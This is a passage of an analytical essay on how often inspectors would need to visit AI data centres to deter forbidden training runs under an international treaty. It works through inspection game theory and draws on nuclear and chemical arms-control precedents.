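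If all the sites are declared, splitting a run across them can make it easier to catch. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100 chips each would need 29 days for 10^26 operations at 40% of full speed, the same as one site with 100,000 chips. With 5.5 visits a year to each site and q at 50%, inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding the run at the single large site, and an almost 99% chance of finding it at one or more of the twenty smaller ones. But a small part of a run may be harder to recognise, and if q falls to 5%, the chance with twenty sites drops to about 35%.

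The advantage disappears if small sites are exempt from visits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* examines how cloud providers could notice customers who split their work to avoid regulation. It concludes that detection is probably feasible under realistic assumptions about what providers can see, though future changes in AI workloads could defeat the proposed method. A cloud provider could act as a permanent inspector, but only for violations by its customers. This would not help against a government that controls the provider.

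### How many visits in total

In early December 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 large AI data centres, some of them still under construction. Of the 96 sites on the list in mid-November, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* showed 76 as operating and 20 as being built. The table covers several possible numbers of sites, and assumes 5.5 visits a year to each site and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each visit to an honest operator.

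| Sites | Basis for the number | Visits a year | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | Operating sites on Epoch AI's list | 420 | 21 |
| 100 | All sites on the list, rounded | 550 | 28 |
| 165 | Operating sites worldwide, if those not on the list are similar in size | 910 | 45 |
| 500 | Epoch AI's separate database of GPU clusters, rounded down | 2,750 | 138 |

The third row divides the 76 operating sites by 46%, Epoch AI's estimate of its list's coverage. The interval around that estimate gives a range of about 95 to 250 sites. The true number is probably near or above the upper end, because Epoch AI says its list may miss many smaller sites. A site can also include several buildings up to about 10 km apart, so a visit might need more than one team.

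The registration threshold could change the total much more than any of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an agreement that would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) supports the plan but says the plan did not adequately address one threat, which the title identifies as training spread over many places.

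If a million H100 chips were in clusters of 100, inspectors would have 10,000 more sites to cover, but they would need far fewer than the 55,000 visits a year it would take to visit each one 5.5 times. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 1,000 of these clusters for a month. With 1,000 visits a year, or one per cluster every ten years on average, inspectors would have a 98% chance of finding at least one part of the run if q is 50%, and a 33% chance if q is 5%.

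#### Compared with nuclear and chemical inspections

Making 550 visits to 100 sites would be manageable by the standards of existing inspectorates. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, more than five times as many, but it visits each location only 2.3 times on average, compared with 5.5 times here.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be a closer match in size. It has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. India (2025) told member states that the OPCW planned only 210 inspections of chemical industry sites for 2026, and urged it to return to its pre-pandemic 241 a year. Inspecting 100 AI sites would take more than twice as many visits as the 210 planned.

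The number of inspectors needed depends on how long each visit takes and how many people it involves. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA staff spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or less than five days per activity. Divided among the 280 inspectors the agency had in 2021, that is about 50 days each per year. At that pace, 550 similar visits would need about 50 inspectors. If a visit to a data centre took four people five days, the inspectorate would need more than 200.

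Money should be a smaller obstacle than staffing. At the IAEA's average of about €52,000 per activity, 550 visits would cost €29 million a year. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, which puts the 15.7 gigawatts at the sites on its list at about $600 billion.

With 28 false alarms a year, each operator would face one every three or four years. If each took two weeks to resolve, inspectors would have about one open case at any time. This seems tolerable if the inspectorate handles the cases quietly. But at sites where the evidence lasts only a month, 17 visits a year would triple the number of false alarms to more than 80. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* finds that reducing false sanctions encourages developers to join an agreement and to obey it, so the inspectorate has a reason to improve its tests even if honest operators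 rarely complain.

### Inspectors who stay at the site

The fastest sites would need visits so often that inspectors might as well live there. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside the missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside the Hercules plant in Utah.

A team of thirty resident inspectors, each working 220 days a year, provides 6,600 working days. A site that needs 5.5 visits a year, each taking four people five days, requires 110. The same thirty people could therefore cover 60 ordinary sites. At Colossus 2, however, 260 visits of this length a year would take 5,200 working days, nearly 80% of what the resident team provides. Stationing thirty residents at each of 100 sites would require 3,000 people, ten times the number of IAEA inspectors.

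The inspectors at Votkinsk had an easier task, because they were looking for missiles that had to leave by truck. Resident inspectors at a data centre could watch for chips leaving in the same way, but they could not tell a permitted computation from a forbidden one by looking at the racks, however long they stayed. Their presence would raise the probability of detecting forbidden training only if they had instruments that could recognise it.

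Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't propose a visit rate, but their preference for continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop, fits the formula. Monitoring that records everything lengthens the evidence window, and inspectors can then focus on the monitoring equipment. If a broken seal or an altered sensor stays detectable for a year and each visit has a 50% chance of finding it, 1.4 visits a year are enough to deter cheating when the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught.

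Inspectors could rely on so few visits only if the monitoring equipment were very good. If someone could tamper with it and erase the traces within a month, the site would need 17 visits again. A sensible first agreement might place resident inspectors at a few of the fastest sites and have inspectors visit the others at random, then reduce both the resident inspectors and the random visits as the equipment withstands repeated attempts to defeat it.

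## Where the models fail for states and AI developers

The visit rates for data centres depend on invented gains and penalties, and on the assumption that the inspected party is a single rational player who weighs one against the other. Game theorists need such assumptions to get any answer at all, and each can be defended, but some fit governments and AI companies much less well than they fit fare dodgers.

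### Nobody has measured the payoffs

A government cannot look up the gain and the penalty for building a nuclear weapon or a forbidden AI model the way a fare dodger can read the fare and the fine on a notice in the tram. The gain depends on whom the government fears and how long it expects to stay in power, and its officials may disagree about how much that gain is worth.

Past behaviour gives only rough bounds on how much a government would gain by cheating. North Korea has kept its weapons programme through two decades of UN sanctions, so its leaders evidently value the programme more than what they have lost through sanctions. But this is only a minimum for one government, and it became known long after inspections had failed to deter that government. We can infer even less about a government that has never cheated, because it may have little to gain, expect a heavy penalty or have no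 interest in a weapon.

Modellers usually respond by leaving out the payoffs and minimising the detection time instead. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, the game theorist Akira Okada explains that the analyst needs "political parameters", meaning the gains and losses, only to find out whether inspections deter anyone.

This is a good answer for an official who has three visits to schedule, but a shorter detection time doesn't necessarily deter anyone. Suppose a new schedule cuts the expected detection time from eight months to six. In the model, a state complies if the penalty exceeds what it would gain before detection. The new schedule therefore changes the decision only for states whose penalty is worth between six and eight months of gains from a violation. States with larger penalties already complied, and those with smaller ones will violate under either schedule. Nobody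 knows how many states, if any, are in that range.

In their 2010 study, Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that many of the assumptions they need "may be disputed", including those about how a state would behave if it started a violation. In their book, they add that an interesting solution may sometimes justify the model. That is a weak reason to trust a visit rate, because assumptions can be consistent and lead to an elegant solution even if no government satisfies them.

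### After detection

The size of the penalty depends on what other governments do after inspectors report a violation. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem before most of the mathematics existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, compared his argument with what had happened since.

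Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also thought sanctions would be hard to keep up, because the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that had already happened.

Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. *Restorative* measures return both sides to where they stood before the agreement, for example by resuming the tests it banned. He described how a cheater would see a purely restorative response: "heads you lose, tails we're even". *Punitive* measures leave the violator worse off than before the agreement.

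In the deterrence formula, a violator that loses nothing when caught has a penalty b of zero, so the detection probability needed to deter it, d/(b+d), is 100%. Even with a 99% chance of detection, it still expects to gain from a violation. The exception is a violator that values the agreement, since it loses the agreement when the other side walks away.

Punitive measures deter better, but the countries that impose them also have to pay for more weapons and risk an arms race. A potential violator will therefore consider how likely those countries are to impose them. Take the government that gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 40 if others punish it. If it also keeps its gain when a violation is detected but not punished, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of punishment after detection must exceed 20% to deter it.

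| Chance that others punish a detected violation | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | no detection probability deters |

An inspectorate can improve its chance of detection with more visits or better instruments, but it has little influence over the chance of punishment.

#### North Korea

Inspectors in North Korea took samples in 1992 that contradicted the country's declaration. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, count this as a success because the NPT and the IAEA exposed the violations and gave other governments credible evidence to act on. The treaty and the agency could do no more, since they were not designed for enforcement.

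The other governments used the evidence to bargain. Iran Watch's *The Next North Korea?* describes the Agreed Framework of October 1994, in which North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for power reactors and heavy fuel oil. The deal began to break down in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In November 2026 the IAEA said the country was enlarging its original enrichment plant, according to Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

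Roberts notes that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, credited sanctions with an important role in bringing North Korea to the 1994 deal. But another government could also have concluded from the deal that it could trade a detected violation for fuel and reactors, and it would then expect a smaller penalty for its own violations.

Peh and Park's defence of the inspectors is fair, because governments can't respond to a violation they don't know about. But it doesn't fix the deterrence models, which assume that detection hurts the violator. Peh and Park also describe a circular problem. Strong enforcement encourages compliance, but governments are more willing to enforce a treaty when most states already comply, because enforcement then takes fewer resources.

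Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea withdrew, concludes that the agency and the Security Council must act promptly and decisively, and that the agency needs more authority during a crisis. In a 2018 article for the Carnegie Endowment, he found it disturbing that the events of 2003 had led to no reform comparable to the Additional Protocol, which followed the discoveries in Iraq.

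#### Iran

Israel and the United States responded to Iran with military force, bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025 and launching further strikes on the country on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA can't verify Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which inspectors should normally check every month under the agency's guidelines. The agency's director general has said the uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

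Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and had to cancel. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, and by November 2026 it was "increasingly concerned" about the site (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). That month, Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

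None of the models discussed so far includes a penalty that ends inspections. The penalty in these models is also a loss relative to compliance, so a threat deters only to the extent that compliance removes it. Suppose a government would lose 40 if it were attacked, and an attack is certain if inspectors detect a violation, while a successful violation is again worth 10.

- If a government that complies expects no attack, the threshold is 20%.
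- If it expects an attack half the time even when it complies, being caught costs it only 20 more than complying, and the threshold rises to 33%.
- If it also believes that a finished weapon would prevent the attack, an undetected violation is worth 30 more than complying, and the threshold is 60%.

New America's *When Force Replaces Frameworks* argues that force once backed the nuclear deal with Iran, but that since the United States left the deal, countries have used force without a shared expectation of new binding limits. If Iran's leaders agree, further threats may do little to make compliance attractive.

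#### Powerful protectors and decisive leads

Some violators can expect to go unpunished. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. A protector with a Security Council veto can block a response even when many countries want one. In 2017, international investigators concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin in Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

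An AI treaty would face this problem from the start, because the United States and China both have a veto in the UN Security Council. Each would have to respond to the other's violations itself, for example by withholding trade or ending its own restraint. Ending restraint, which is Iklé's restorative response, deters only a violator that values the agreement.

A violator is harder still to deter if it expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive lead over its rivals. Its gain would be very large, and the rivals may no longer be able to punish it once the model is finished. Suppose the lead is worth 100, and the others can impose a loss of 40 before the training run ends but none afterwards. To deter the violator, inspectors would need a chance of more than 100/140, or 71%, of catching the run in progress. Records that reveal the run only afterwards would not deter it.

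However, a government has to be very confident to value a violation so highly. It must expect the run to succeed, its rivals to be well behind, and the lead to last long enough to be useful. Serious doubts about any of these would bring the gain well below 100.

States with vetoes have also backed down. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that a radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and agreed to dismantle it. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study by the American think tank NIPP, includes this as one of four cases in its attempt to answer Iklé's question. Moscow wanted further arms agreements with Washington at the time, so it had something to lose even though it could veto any Security Council resolution against it.

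### Who is the inspectee?

A state would sign an AI treaty, but a company would probably be the one to carry out any forbidden training. Most inspection models treat the state and the company as one player.

A case from South Korea shows what this leaves out. In August 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. About 14 scientists took part and produced only 200 milligrams, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The government said that only the institute's president had authorised the work, and that the government itself had learned of it in June 2004.

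But South Korea had twice refused the agency's requests to visit the institute's laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. A source in Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* said the claim of ignorance raised serious questions, because the experiments took place in government facilities.

The agency's board called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern" but welcomed the country's cooperation (IAEA 2004). The board did not refer South Korea to the Security Council.

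If the government really didn't know, the threat of sanctions against South Korea could not have influenced its decision, because it made none. The scientists decided, and they may have thought more about their careers than about the Security Council. For an AI company that breaks a treaty, there are three cases:

| The government is | Who decides to violate | Effect of threatening the state with sanctions |
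|---|---|---|
| Unaware | The company | None on the company, unless the government supervises it more closely as a result |
| Indifferent | The company, although the government could stop it | Gives the government a reason to stop it |
| Complicit | The government, with or without the company | The same as in the models |

Fines can deter a company that acts alone, but a complicit government can refund them or never impose them.

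The main argument for treating a state and its companies as a single player is practical. States sign treaties, and a state that has to answer for its companies has a reason to supervise them. If ignorance were an excuse, governments would have a reason not to look for violations. It therefore seems sensible to hold the state responsible in all three cases, but treat a violation more leniently if the government discovers and reports it.

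A company isn't a single player either. In a model by Samuel and Dougherty (2025), a short-sighted chief executive chooses a product design that is worse for both the owners and society than the one the owners want. Similarly, an executive who approves a forbidden training run may have left by the time inspectors find it, leaving the owners to pay the fine.

#### Fines in today's AI laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher, for developers of general-purpose models.

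For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion. If the fine were its only loss from being caught, these would be the deterrence thresholds:

| Gain from an undetected violation | Threshold with a $1 million fine | Threshold with a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 0.07% |
| $500 million | 99.8% | 25% |
| $5 billion | 99.98% | 77% |

The comparison is unfair to both laws because their duties differ from those of a treaty that limits training. The RAISE Act mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer may gain very little by filing a report late, so a small fine could be enough to deter it. A developer that is caught may also lose customers, and the European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

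The table shows that a treaty could not adopt these fines unchanged. Deterring a training run that would give the developer a model worth billions would require a much larger penalty, such as the loss of its chips or of the right to operate large data centres.

### Violations that nobody chose

All the models assume that violations are deliberate. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that deliberate violations are the exception. They thought states generally intend to keep their agreements, and attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skills, and the time it takes to carry out a treaty.

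The United States and Russia both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles, because doing it safely was slow and expensive. A heavy penalty would not have sped up the work. Other members of the convention responded with more reporting and supervision, and both countries eventually finished.

When a state breaches a treaty but gains nothing from it in the models' terms, a larger penalty doesn't change its behaviour, but clearer rules, money and advice might. The same would apply to a data centre whose chip list is out of date because nobody entered the latest repairs.

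George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply so often because many treaties require little more than what states would have done anyway. They called a treaty *deep* if it requires a large departure from what states would otherwise do. States have more to gain by cheating on a deep treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement.

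Good compliance with a shallow treaty is no evidence that a deep one would need few inspection visits. A duty to publish a safety policy is shallow for developers that already publish one, while a cap on training runs is deep for any country whose developers want to exceed it.

Both arguments can be right about different breaches of the same treaty. Suppose an inspectorate finds ten breaches in a year, eight caused by confusion or lack of staff and two deliberate. Perfect deterrence would prevent only the deliberate breaches. Good advice might prevent the other eight, but not the deliberate ones that the treaty was written to stop. For AI, it therefore seems reasonable to treat a first bookkeeping error as an honest mistake, and to threaten heavy penalties only for breaches large enough to hide a forbidden run.

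### Violators who change their methods

In the models, a violation stays the same from one visit to the next, but a real company that is caught can change its methods and start again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a game in which a regulator commits to a detection technology and a firm can pay to redesign its conduct after each sanction. The regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch.

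If sanctions are limited, the game has three kinds of equilibrium: full compliance, harm until the regulator recognises it, and endless redesign. In a simplified example of how they arise, a firm gains 1 for every month of violation, pays a fine of 3 when caught, and spends 2 on each redesign.

| Months until detection | Value of the first violation | Value of each redesign | What the firm does |
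|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 7 | Redesigns every time, with about one case a year |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | Redesigns every time, with about two cases a year |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | Violates once and stops when caught |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | Complies |

Cutting the detection time from twelve months to six doubles the regulator's caseload but doesn't reduce the harm, because the firm still violates all year. The firm stops violating after being caught only when detection takes less than five months. This matches the main finding of Jin and colleagues, that investment in monitoring reduces harm only above a certain level and may just create more work below it.

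They also find that the level rises if AI makes redesign cheaper for the firm. In the example, if a redesign costs 0.5 instead of 2, the regulator has to detect violations within three and a half months.

False alarms also matter when people have to review what the software flags. If reviewers can check only 100 flags a month and 20 of those are genuine, a tool that produces more flags of the same quality won't help them confirm more violations. Raising the share of genuine flags to 40% would double the number they confirm.

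This model is about regulators and firms, so it doesn't directly describe a treaty. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, which develops the same idea for competition law, predicts that it will also hold for phishing, robocalls and investment scams. The paper also distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising that it is harmful. An AI inspectorate might have trouble with both. Its instruments could miss a new way of disguising training, or they could record it correctly without anyone realising that it broke the rules.

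The rules can also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so they expect AI inspection procedures to need constant revision. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and better algorithms later produce an equally capable model with a third as many operations. Developers could then build dangerous models without exceeding the limit, even if inspectors detected every violation of it.

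A treaty can address part of this objection by fixing the aim and letting a technical committee adjust the limits and procedures. Game theory can also handle changing rules, but each change requires a new estimate of the detection probability. The rate at which inspectors found hidden training in an exercise two years ago may be a poor guide to the rate under today's methods.

### What the models can still do

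Planners can make some comparisons without knowing a government's payoffs. In the formula for random visits, the unknown gain and penalty change the number of visits by the same factor under every plan for a site, so a planner can still choose between better instruments and more inspectors.

Other rankings depend on the payoffs. For example, whether records can replace visits depends on whether a developer would lose more from sanctions than its model is worth. In such cases, the formulas at least show which payoffs to compare when choosing between the plans, though not which payoff is larger.

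The models can also show what penalty is assumed by rules that nobody derived from a model, such as the 20% rule for spent-fuel stores. Negotiators who propose five visits a year to every large data centre would also be relying on an unstated penalty. To use the model, they would have to state how large that penalty is and who would impose it.
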